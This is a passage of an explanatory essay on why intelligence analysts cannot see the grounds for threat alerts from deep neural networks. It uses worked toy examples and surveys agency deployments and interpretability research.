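# Why intelligence analysts cannot see how deep neural networks identify threats, and how far they can question the results

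## What is an intelligence analyst asked to do with an algorithm's alert?

Intelligence agencies and armed forces collect more video, imagery, intercepted communications and records than their staff can examine, so they use deep neural networks to search them. A deep neural network is a program made of many layers of simple numerical units. The strengths of the connections between units are learned from data rather than set by a programmer. When part of the incoming data scores highly enough, the system issues an alert, which directs an analyst's attention to a person, an object or an activity. The analyst usually receives a score with the alert, but no explanation of why the network picked that item.

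### The analyst's job

An intelligence analyst forms a view of what is probably happening from incomplete and sometimes deliberately misleading information, then passes that view to someone who has to make a decision. MI5 says in *Analysing intelligence*, its public account of the work, that the material "often does not show the full picture". British practice separates analysis from assessment. According to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which serves the prime minister and the National Security Council, assessment adds a judgement about the "so what?", meaning how the analysis bears on the decision of the customer (the minister, official or officer who will use the product).

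In *The Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, the UK government also expects analysts to understand which decision the customer faces, evaluate their sources, and record those sources clearly enough for a later audit.

Commanders have a different job from analysts. They need intelligence to inform their decisions, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-Intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations*, but the decisions remain theirs. Analysts and commanders can work physically close together. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, a public interview, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said that 1,000 to 1,500 of its roughly 16,000 people worked alongside military commands. NGA analyses imagery, and one of its tasks is "positive identification",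 which means telling the officer who may authorise a strike how confident the agency is that the thing in the picture is a combatant or a military object.

The software engineers who build the network have a third kind of job. They choose training examples, adjust the program and measure how often it errs over thousands of test cases. An error rate of two per cent may be an excellent result for them, but an analyst looking at an alert about one truck needs to know whether that particular alert is wrong.

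### From sensor to action

Suppose a drone circles over a town at night and sends infrared video to a ground station. A pickup stops at the side of a road. Two people get out, dig for four minutes and drive away.

The first step after the sensor is detection, in which a network marks the patches of each frame that it classifies as vehicles or people. These patches can be tiny. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sought software to search aerial video in *Video and Image Retrieval and Analysis Tool (VIRAT)* (2008). This call for proposals told bidders to expect each pixel to cover 20 to 30 centimetres of ground, which makes a person seen from above about two pixels wide at the shoulders. Detection is harder still in satellite images. Whitworth, giving a deliberately inexact figure, spoke of objects that fill two hundred-thousandths of one per cent of the field of view, which is 200 pixels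 in an image of a billion.

Next, tracking software links the patches from frame to frame, so that the pickup at 02:10 and the pickup at 02:14 count as one vehicle with one path. The system then combines the path with other data, such as a record of a phone at the same spot or a report of a bomb on that road last month. A model scores how closely the result matches the activities it learned to pick out, and if the score is high enough, an alert appears on the analyst's screen.

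The analyst then replays the clip, looks at earlier images of the same verge, checks whether a repair crew was due, and considers what else would explain four minutes of digging. Her report might say that two people probably buried a device, with moderate confidence. The commander who reads it can send a patrol, close the road, keep watching or order a strike. In military doctrine, the stage between collecting the data and delivering the report is called "processing, exploitation and dissemination". *JDN 1/23*, the UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine note on surveillance and reconnaissance, has a chapter on it.

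Real systems merge or reorder some of these steps, but a mistake in an early step still affects the later ones. If the tracking software mixes up two pickups at a junction, every later step analyzes the wrong vehicle, and the resulting alert looks the same as a correct one.

The same scene supplies an example for each of the terms that the rest of the subject depends on.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
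|---|---|---|
| Alert | An output that directs an analyst's attention to a person, object or activity | "Possible buried device, north verge, 02:10" |
| Score | The number a network assigns to an input | The clip of the pickup scores 0.87 |
| Threshold | The cut-off above which an input becomes an alert | With the cut-off at 0.80 the analyst hears of the pickup; at 0.90 she does not |
| False positive | An alert on something that is not a threat | The two people were mending a water pipe |
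| Base rate | The share of all examined cases that are real threats, before any alert is considered | Five of every 100,000 roadside stops involve a bomb |
| Ground truth | The fact of the matter against which someone can check an alert | A search team digs up the verge and finds a pipe joint |
| Opacity | The condition in which a person can see a system's inputs and outputs but not why one led to the other | The analyst has the clip and the 0.87, and cannot tell whether the digging, the hour or the type of vehicle produced it |

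Someone has to choose the threshold for an alert. With a lower threshold, the software misses fewer bombs but flags more people who are only mending pipes. For live video, DARPA's call for proposals asked for both a high probability of detection and a low false alarm rate, because false alarms cause delay, extra work and frustration. For searches of archived video, DARPA would accept more false alarms, provided that the software ranked the most likely matches first, as a web search does.

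Ground truth is less certain than the term suggests. For training and testing, DARPA promised its contractors "ground truth annotations" by subject matter experts, which are the experts' interpretations of what a clip shows. In operations, there may be nobody to check an alert by digging up the roadside.

### Why machines entered the chain

Before automation, people did the detecting. DARPA reported in 2008 that the military had several analysts watch the same live video of crowded urban areas. Each analyst checked one portion of the picture for a list of activities and objects, and alerted the proper authorities on spotting one. Such analysts were scarce, and DARPA expected future sensors to cover more than 25 square kilometres at once. Analysts reviewed very little archived video because they had to search through the recordings by hand.

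A year later DARPA sought proposals for a programme named Deep Learning. The Register's *DARPA AI will trawl petabytes of UAV vid for enemy cows* (2009) quoted the solicitation at length, with some mockery. The solicitation put the yearly output of drone video in the petabyte range (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and listed fatigue, boredom and limited attention among the reasons human performance varies. It also criticised "shallow" methods, which have few layers. A shallow program that had learned to recognise horses from a large set of labelled pictures would have to start almost from scratch on cows. DARPA hoped a deeper program would form a general representation of four-legged animals by itself, even from unlabelled images, and so need far fewer labelled pictures of cows.

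DARPA's deep learning programme began in 2010. *Deep Learning* (2020), the agency's retrospective, describes the aim as algorithms that detect and classify objects and activities, with machine-assisted surveillance among the intended uses. It also credits the programme with many of the techniques behind the later boom in AI, though here DARPA is judging its own investment. DARPA was attracted by networks' ability to form their own representations, which also explains part of the analyst's later difficulty, because no engineer has written down what those representations are.

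Deployment came with Project Maven, which the deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work, established on 26 April 2017. The US Department of Defense's memorandum *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team Project Maven* (2017) ordered a new team to turn the department's "enormous volume of data" into usable intelligence at speed. The team's first task was to provide computer vision for "object detection, classification, and alerts" in drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. In Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017), the project's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, said the project was needed because analysts spent 80 per cent of their time on mundane tasks involved in watching video, and typed what they saw into a spreadsheet by hand.

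Project Maven's aims were modest at that stage. In the US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, hoped that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three. He said the immediate focus was 38 classes of objects, and that AI would not select targets in combat any time soon.

### Objects, activities and threats

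An analyst can check an alert that reads "truck" by looking at the picture. If haze and resolution permit, two competent analysts will mostly agree on whether it shows a truck. Analysts could check alerts for Maven's 38 classes in the same way.

In 2008, DARPA had asked for something harder. Its call for proposals put activities first and defined an activity as a composition of several events or actions. The activities it listed as important to intelligence analysts included digging, loitering, gathering, exchanging objects and evading a checkpoint. Some of these labels require more inference from the image than others. "Digging" describes a movement. "Loitering" also implies that the person has no good reason to be standing there. "Evading a checkpoint" attributes a purpose, but a driver who turns off before the barrier may simply live on that road.

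"Suspicious gathering" is an interpretation presented as a detection, and it goes further beyond what the video shows than anything on DARPA's list. The video shows eight people beside a wall. The label "suspicious" comes either from the people who labelled the training examples or from a statistical rule under which gatherings at that place and hour are rare. The analyst therefore can't confirm or refute that the gathering is suspicious by replaying the clip.

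This second kind of alert is in use. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's public description of its programmes, lists "directing analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real-time" among Maven's achievements. Another NGA programme, ASPEN, supports pattern-of-life analysis, which records the habitual movements and contacts of a person or place so that departures from habit stand out, including innocent ones such as a funeral.

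### What the agencies do with AI in 2026

Most public information about these alerts comes from agency leaders, who have reasons to sound enthusiastic and seldom give error rates. Their statements are therefore better evidence of where analysts now receive alerts than of how good the alerts are. MI5 confirms that it increasingly uses AI to support analysis but will not describe its methods because, it says, adversaries could use the details to evade detection.

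Imagery analysis has gone furthest in adopting AI. In Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025), Whitworth counted 20,000 active users of NGA Maven across the US services and combatant commands. NGA expects that the volume of geospatial data could triple within five to ten years. It has also begun to send out products that no analyst has handled. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that these carry a notice reading "machine-generated GEOINT", with a matrix showing whether a machine interpreted the image or only distributed the result. Whitworth wanted readers to know this so that they could ask further questions. As he described it, the notice shows which steps a machine performed, but not why it reached its result.

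In signals intelligence, the first use is triage. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes a programme at the US National Security Agency (NSA) that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so that analysts can concentrate on the relevant fraction of millions of intercepted communications. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster". In GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*, the NSA's deputy director, Kosiba, said the aim was to enhance analysts, not replace them. In a May 2026 lecture, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, also mentioned AI that translates foreign languages and finds "needles in haystacks" (full text in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up 'hybrid activity'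 against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace*, 2026).

The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, also announced AI "coworkers" that will draft key judgements, compare drafts with the agency's standards and flag trends for analysts to review. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the director, John Ratcliffe, as saying, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach".

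Another CIA official, Larry Taxson, described to an industry audience a morning when the analyst arrives and the system has already sifted and ranked the night's intelligence. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, reported this as the agency's vision. The analyst could question the items at the top of the list, but she might never learn what the system ranked too low for her to read.

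### The worry that analysts reported

A neural network's alert gives the analyst a score, such as 0.87, with no explanation of what it was based on. When a human watcher raised the alert, the analyst could ask her what she had seen. She might answer that the men kept looking over their shoulders, or admit that the picture was poor and she was guessing, and either answer would change how much weight the alert deserved.

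Jason Matheny joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, in 2009 and later became its director. He recounted in Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI* that when he asked analysts what they needed, they always asked for more accurate predictions. He would then ask whether they would use an AI model that forecast political instability, weapons tests or outbreaks of disease. They were keen, but only if they could explain the model to a decision-maker such as the secretary of defense. If a model predicted that North Korea was about to bomb Alaska, they did not want to be left "thinking the system could be wrong but not being sure why or how".

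This is one official's recollection of informal conversations, and it concerned forecasting models, not video alerts. It is still useful because it describes two demands, and a system could meet one without meeting the other. The first is that an analyst who briefs a minister has to explain how she knows something, and "the system gave it a high score" is a weak explanation. The second is that she needs to know what kinds of mistakes the system makes. If she knows that a network tends to confuse night-time road repairs with bomb-laying, she can check for road repairs. If she knows only that it is wrong in some fraction of cases, she cannot tell whether tonight's alert is one of them. She can then only trust it, ignore it or start the inquiry again from the raw video, which is the work the machine was meant to save.

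The agencies have not settled how to handle this. The Cipher Brief reports Ellis as saying that CIA analysts are still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI output. The article lists the level of confidence that should accompany a machine-generated insight among the open questions.

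## How does a deep network pick out an activity, and why are its grounds hidden?

The software that flagged the pickup on the verge turned the clip into numbers, multiplied and added them through many layers, and compared the last number with a cut-off. An engineer with access to the program could print every step, but the printout would not show what in the clip mattered. This is partly because of the software's design, since a classifier, an anomaly detector and a language model arrive at their scores in different ways.

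### A classifier trained on labelled clips

A classifier sorts inputs into categories that its developers chose in advance, such as "digging" and "not digging". Each input is a block of numbers. For example, a patch of infrared video 64 pixels wide, 64 pixels high and 16 frames long consists of 65,536 numbers, each the brightness of one pixel in one frame.

These numbers pass through layers of units. As Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* explains for lay readers, each unit converts many numerical inputs into a single output, which goes on to the next layer. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and outputs the total if it is above zero and nothing otherwise:

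h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Without the cut at zero, any stack of layers would reduce to one large weighted sum, so the effect of one input could never depend on another. A night-time stop, for example, would add the same amount to the total whether or not anyone got out and dug.

A feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a group of units, responds to with a large output. In image networks, the early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of contrast. Later layers combine these to detect wheels, whole vehicles or, over several frames, repeated arm movements. The last layer produces a weighted sum z, and the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts z to a score between 0 and 1.

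The weights begin as random numbers. During training, the software runs a labelled clip through the network, measures how far the score is from the label (1 for digging, 0 for anything else), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have narrowed the gap. It repeats this for many clips, usually several times each. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers only have to design this process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

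### A network small enough to read

A network with three inputs and two hidden units (units between the input and the output) shows how a score can lose its grounds. Let x₁ be 1 if a vehicle stopped at night, x₂ be 1 if somebody loitered by the road, and x₃ be 1 if the sensor picked up a heat source on the ground. Each is otherwise 0. The hidden units are

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ + x₃ − 1),

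the score is σ(2h₁ + 2h₂ − 1), and the threshold is 0.7. The first hidden unit outputs 1 only when a night stop and loitering occur together, and the second only when loitering and a heat source do.

| Night stop | Loitering | Heat source | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | No |
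| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | Yes |

In the top row, the final sum is 2 × 1 + 2 × 0 − 1 = 1, so the score is σ(1) = 0.73. The row below gives the same sum through the other unit. Loitering alone leaves both units at zero, so the sum is −1 and the score is 0.27.

The two alerts at 0.73 call for different checks. A night stop with loitering might be a driver with a puncture, so the analyst would look for a jack or a tow truck. Loitering around a heat source in daylight might be a crew laying hot tarmac, so she would ask the roads department. She cannot tell from 0.73 alone which check to make. In this example, somebody could easily solve the problem by giving her the values of h₁ and h₂.

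Training makes even this small network harder to interpret. Suppose a clip of the kind in the top row actually shows two men mending a water pipe, and the developers add it to the training set with the label 0. For each weight in the last layer, the standard rule multiplies a small step size by the error (0.73 − 0) and by the output of the unit the weight applies to, then subtracts the result from the weight. With a step size of 0.1, and the first layer left unchanged for simplicity, the weight on h₁ falls from 2 to about 1.93. The weight on h₂ does not change, because h₂ was zero. The constant falls from −1 to about −1.07.

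A night stop with loitering now scores 0.70, just above the threshold. Because the constant applies to every input, the update also lowered the score for loitering by a heat source from 0.73 to 0.72, even though the clip contained no heat source. The new weights contain no record of the water pipe. After a million such steps, each weight is the sum of small adjustments from different examples, and nobody can identify those examples by looking at the weight.

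### A detector of departures from the usual

Few agencies will have thousands of clips of people burying bombs, and a classifier needs such examples. An anomaly detector does without them. Developers train it on a large stock of ordinary footage or records, and the task is either to reproduce each input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer (this design is an autoencoder) or to predict the next few moments from the previous ones. The narrow layer cannot hold every detail, so training favours whatever regularities run through the data. The score is the error:

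e(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²

Here x is what the sensor recorded and x̂ is the reconstruction or prediction.

In such a system, an event counts as normal if the network reproduces or predicts it with little error, which usually means that it resembles what was common in the training data. Normal events can therefore be harmful. If insurgents dug up the same verge every week while the developers were collecting footage, digging there would count as normal.

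A detector might monitor a compound using two numbers, the vehicles parked outside (x₁) and the people in the yard (x₂), each scaled so that a busy day is near 1. On ordinary days the two rise and fall together. A middle layer with a single unit can hold only one number, and training would push it towards the average of the two, which then serves as the reconstruction of both. A day at (0.8, 0.8) is reconstructed with no error. A day with many vehicles and few people, (0.9, 0.1), is reconstructed as (0.5, 0.5), and the error is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. A day with few vehicles and many people, (0.1, 0.9), which might be mourners arriving on foot, has the same reconstruction and the same error.

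The two opposite departures have the same score, much as the two roadside alerts did. Splitting the error between the inputs does not show whether the number of vehicles or the number of people is unusual, because each contributes 0.16. A day at (3, 3), with three times the vehicles and three times the people of any busy day on record, produces no error because the detector learned the ratio between them, and that ratio has not changed. Real autoencoders are far more complicated and may well fail to reproduce such a day, but the developers would have to test for this, since the formula guarantees nothing about events outside the training data.

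An anomaly alert gives the analyst less to check than a classifier's output, which includes a category she can try to confirm. The alert indicates only that the activity differs from an expected pattern, and that pattern is encoded in the network's weights, where she cannot read it.

### A language model that sorts reports

Language models increasingly do the first sift of text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes their usual design, the transformer. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces new tokens one at a time. Its attention layers move information between positions in the text, so the model can use a name from the first sentence when it processes "he" in the fourth. Between these are layers of ordinary units, which process the information at each position.

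At the end, the model assigns a number z to every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities by dividing e raised to each z by the sum of all such terms. A triage system can prompt the model with a report and a yes-or-no question about whether it bears on preparations for an attack, read off the probability of "yes", and sort the night's reports by that probability. If "yes" has a z of 2, "no" has a z of 1 and the other tokens' terms are negligible, the probability of "yes" is e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73. Other systems represent the analyst's question and each report as long lists of numbers and rank the reports by how closely their lists match the question's, or have the model write out an ordered list of reports.

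The model writes a summary by repeating the same step, adding each token to the text before computing the next. The analyst can check each statement in the summary against the original reports, but omissions have no score or other mark, so she would have to read the reports herself to find them.

Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied what happens between a model's input and the token it chooses. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". By tracing which internal features influenced which others, the researchers found that features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with those for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is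 good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, because the researchers had predicted the effect before making the change.

They also found a shortcut alongside the two-step route. If a single word about geography can have two sets of grounds at once, so can a report's place in a ranking. A report might rise because its contents together imply that a workshop is making detonators, and also because it mentions a town that appears in many alarming reports, with both grounds merged into a single probability of "yes".

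### Millions of units without names

The toy network is easy to read because it is small and its inputs have names. Its three yes-or-no inputs allow only eight cases, which a person can write out in full, and its two hidden units can be on or off in four combinations. A network with 300 hidden units is still tiny, but its units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

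AlexNet, an image classifier, has more than 60 million weights. About a decade ago, the computer scientist Jason Yosinski told the magazine Nautilus that to claim some understanding of the network, "you'd have to have some understanding of these 60 million numbers". But he had also built a tool to study such networks one unit at a time. Using a webcam, he found a unit that gave a large output whenever a face came into view, and his software could show that darker eyes and rosier lips would raise the output further.

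His tool could also work backwards, starting from random static and altering it pixel by pixel until a chosen unit reached its highest output. For AlexNet this produced ghostly but recognisable versions of the categories, as long as Yosinski restricted the search to images with the statistical structure of real photographs. Without that restriction, the search produced pure static that the network still labelled with maximum confidence. A unit that responds to faces may therefore be responding to a feature that faces share with a pattern no person would call a face. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who builds rule-based alternatives, objected in the same article that for vision "interpretations are completely within the eye of the beholder". Yosinski's static lends her objection some support, but it doesn't show that the unit is useless for detecting faces in ordinary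 video, where static of that kind never occurs.

A worse problem with going through a network unit by unit is that most units don't correspond to one thing. Sharkey and colleagues recount how researchers kept finding "polysemantic" units, which respond to several kinds of input with nothing obvious in common. The same is true of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information around, and some studies find representations spread over several layers. A unit that was strongly active during the pickup clip might also respond to market awnings and wet tarmac, so an engineer could not tell from its activity alone what it was responding to.

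Theorists had expected something like this since the early 1980s. In a distributed representation, a concept corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The toy network could store its two combinations this way, with one unit holding their sum and another their difference. A later layer could easily recover both combinations, but neither unit would stand for anything a person could sensibly name.

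### More features than units

According to the superposition hypothesis, the leading explanation for polysemantic units, a network can represent more features than it has units as long as each feature is rarely present.

Two units can keep track of three things, such as a truck, a goat and an awning, if these seldom appear in the same patch of video and the units' outputs can be negative. A truck could produce the pair of outputs (1, 0), a goat (−0.5, 0.87) and an awning (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these pairs have equal length and point as far away from one another as possible. A later unit tests for a truck by multiplying each output by the corresponding number in the truck's pair and adding the results. The sum is 1 for a truck and −0.5 for a goat or an awning, and the cut at zero changes the −0.5 to 0. The corresponding tests for goats and awnings work equally well.

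So two units can hold three features without loss if only one is present at a time. If a truck and a goat appear together, the outputs add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the tests for truck and goat each give about 0.5 instead of 1. This interference comes from storing more features than there are units. It matters little when features are rare, and most features appear in few pictures or sentences.

An engineer who inspected only the second of these units would find that its value rises for goats, falls for awnings and stays at zero for trucks. She might call it a goat detector and be unable to explain its response to awnings. The direction of the arrow carries the meaning, and it can't be read from any single unit. A layer with thousands of units has an enormous number of nearly independent directions, so nobody knows in advance how many features there are or which directions represent them.

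Superposition is still a hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the idea is fundamentally right or only useful in practice, and that researchers have no satisfactory formal definition of a feature. There is also direct evidence that networks can settle on methods no person would think of. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to add numbers in clock arithmetic (where 9 plus 5 makes 2) by converting them into waves. Researchers worked out this procedure only afterwards.

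### How much researchers can take apart

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network by finding the internal variables that caused an output, the components that computed them, and the effects of altering them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats this as a stricter standard than heat maps or written reasons can meet, because these may be plausible without matching the network's computation.

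The central tool is the sparse autoencoder, according to *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the outputs of one layer of the first as a combination of features from a much longer list. Researchers train it to reconstruct those outputs with little error while keeping nearly all of the features at zero on any given input. In the example above, it would turn the pair (−0.5, 0.87) back into "goat: 1, truck: 0, awning: 0". Researchers, or increasingly another language model, then name each feature from the inputs that activate it most.

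Researchers can measure what this misses by putting the reconstruction back into the original network and seeing how much worse the network performs. Sharkey and colleagues report that when a reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features replaced the original activity in GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the model did about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. In GPT-2 small, a far smaller model, reconstructions cut performance by 10 per cent when the researchers had trained the autoencoder on data from the task itself, and by 40 per cent when they had trained it on general text. Much of the missing part can be predicted from the original activity, which suggests that the method systematically misses some of the structure rather than just leaving out random noise.

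Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all of the ordinary units in an 18-layer language model with more readable features. Their largest replacement, with 10 million features, gave the same next word as the original on half of a varied set of test prompts. They had chosen prompts where the original predicted the right word without assigning it very high probability, so easy words did not inflate the figure. To study one output, they graph how the features influenced one another. Even after they prune the graph to its most influential parts, it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The method also traces the information that the attention layers moved from one word to another, but does not explain why the model moved it.

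When Lindsey and colleagues in the same group applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, they got what they considered satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their estimate is subjective but frank, given that they had every reason to want the method to work.

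More recent work gives grounds for optimism about narrow questions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, dispute the belief that raw units are hopeless to read. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model with eight billion weights, makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". They looked for a circuit, a small set of units that does the job, and tested it by fixing every other unit of the same kind at its average output. The measure is

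faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the margin by which the model favours the right verb over the wrong one. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone does everything the whole model does. About 200 units came close to that, as compact a description as learned features gave. The older practice had been to measure the layer's combined output, after the units' signals have mixed. Reading the units before that point made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

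Two hundred units is a strikingly small share of the hundreds of thousands in such a model. But the task has a right answer and a tidy structure, and the researchers could build 300 training pairs that differed only in singular and plural. No one can make 300 pairs of clips that differ only in whether the digging is hostile. Arora and colleagues also tried a version that found circuits without contrasting pairs, because they recognise that for many behaviours of interest nobody has a hypothesis to build such pairs from.

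Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) took another approach in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a language model to describe the activity in a layer in plain text, and another copy to rebuild the activity from the text alone. A more accurate rebuild means the text must contain more information about the activity. They report the share of variance recovered from the text, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Their systems reach 0.6 to 0.8 for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, so the descriptions leave out between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation in that one layer.

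The descriptions have already helped developers find faulty training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the developers to training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. But the descriptions can also contain falsehoods. For a passage about a historical dynasty, they may name a king whom the passage never mentions. The theme is usually right, but the details may be wrong, which is a problem for intelligence work, where a name can matter more than a theme. The training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so it does not directly require the descriptions to be true.

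*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, may explain why some parts of a model are easier to read than others. The researchers measured, across a thousand prompts, which words each pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to produce later. This picks out a small set of representations that the model can put into words and also uses in multi-step reasoning. The method showed when a model had detected a bug in a piece of code, or flagged a search result as a likely trick, before it had written anything. However, most of the model's features lie outside this set, and readings from roughly the first third of the layers are noisy and largely uninterpretable. If a triage model ranked a report through several steps of reasoning, the method might reveal some of them. It would probably reveal much less about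 a ranking based on early, automatic processing of the report's wording.

These figures cannot be combined into a single percentage of a network that people understand, because half of the next words, a quarter of the prompts and 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a layer are measures of different things. They all come from language models, so they bear fairly directly on the triage of reports but only loosely on a classifier for drone video. Earlier work on vision, which Ameisen and colleagues mention, offers some encouragement because it found circuits built from units with recognisable visual meanings.

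Researchers disagree about whether deep networks can be made understandable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the present lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He thinks recent advances have put the field on the right track, but worries that AI is advancing faster than the means of interpreting it. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* doubts that the goal makes sense, because an explanation of a terabyte-sized model would have to be both very detailed and short enough for a person to grasp. This is a strong objection to explaining a whole model, but an analyst needs only the grounds for one alert, and the verb circuit shows that a short account of one behaviour can be nearly complete. Nobody has yet shown that researchers can produce such an account for an arbitrary alert, and quickly enough for an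 analyst with a queue of them.

### What training, disclosure or research could remove

An analyst may be unable to see a network's grounds for any of three reasons, which the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016). A company or a state may keep the workings secret. The people affected may lack the technical skill to follow them. Or the mathematics may operate on huge numbers of variables at once, in a way that does not match how people reason about meaning. Most of the difficulties described so far, from polysemantic units to half-explained prompts, are of this third kind.

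In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who cannot see how a system works and whether they could ever find out. Opacity is shallow if the people who receive a system's output do not know how it was reached, but the institution running the system could find out and tell them. His example is a bank that informs a customer that "the system has decided". Under standard opacity, the technical experts do not know either, as with trained neural networks. Deep opacity is a limit on what even a perfect expert could know. Müller calls these experts "analysts", meaning specialists in data and software. An intelligence analyst is in most respects closer to the bank's customer.

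| What the analyst lacks | Burrell's term | Müller's term | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which clips the developers trained on, who labelled them, where the threshold is and how often the system errs | Secrecy | Shallow | Disclosure |
| What a score, a reconstruction error or a ranking measures | Lack of skill | No separate term; closest to shallow | Training |
| Why these weights gave this clip 0.87 | Mismatch of scale | Standard | Research, so far in part |
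| What else the same records might reveal to later methods or alongside other data | None | Deep | Nothing, in advance |

Training analysts is the easiest remedy. By working through an example like the toy network, an analyst can learn in an afternoon that the same score can rest on different grounds, that "anomalous" means "poorly predicted", and that a summary doesn't show what it omits. She will then know what to ask about an alert, but not the answers for tonight's pickup.

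Agencies and contractors could tell analysts much more about these systems than they usually do. Agencies have good reasons to hide their methods from adversaries, but weaker reasons to hide them from their own cleared staff. If the developers told the analyst that almost all of their digging clips came from one province in summer, she would treat an alert from a snow-covered road with more care. Contractors may resist for commercial reasons, and she may not hold the clearance for every source that fed into the alert, but people chose these restrictions and could change them. Even full disclosure of the network's weights would not help her, though, because the engineers already have the weights and still cannot read the grounds for an alert from them.

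Training and disclosure cannot remove the opacity that the developers share. Only research can reduce it, and some philosophers argue that research could never remove all of it. Müller makes the more practical point that a person who asks why a system produced a decision usually wants a justification, meaning reasons she could give to somebody else, and a causal account of the machinery may not provide one. A perfect trace of the pickup clip through every layer might end in a feature that responds to a certain combination of shadow, hour and movement. The analyst would then know what caused the 0.87, but she would still have to judge whether that combination is a reason to think that anyone buried a bomb.

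Deep opacity is a different problem, which concerns data and hardly affects the question about the pickup. An agency that stores a year of phone locations can say what its present software extracts from them, but not what later methods will extract or what combining them with other records will reveal. Müller worries about privacy, since no one can give informed consent to uses that nobody can foresee. He suggests collecting less data, adding random noise to the records, or working with totals for whole populations. These remedies are more useful for statistical work than for learning about one particular truck.

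## What does an alert mean when it rests on association?

The pickup clip may have scored 0.87 only because it resembles earlier clips of people burying bombs. If so, the alert rests on association and means that this clip looks like those. Resemblance can be good evidence, and an experienced analyst relies on it too when a scene reminds her of an earlier attack. But it doesn't establish what the two people were doing by the road, and it doesn't directly answer the commander's question about what will happen if he sends a patrol.

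### Pearl's three rungs

In *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions onto a ladder with three rungs. The lowest rung, association, covers what one observation implies about another, such as how likely a bomb is if a phone near the verge has gone silent. The second, intervention, covers what would happen if somebody acted, for instance by jamming every phone in the district. The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened if the past had been different, such as whether a bomb would still have been there if a phone that was off had stayed on.

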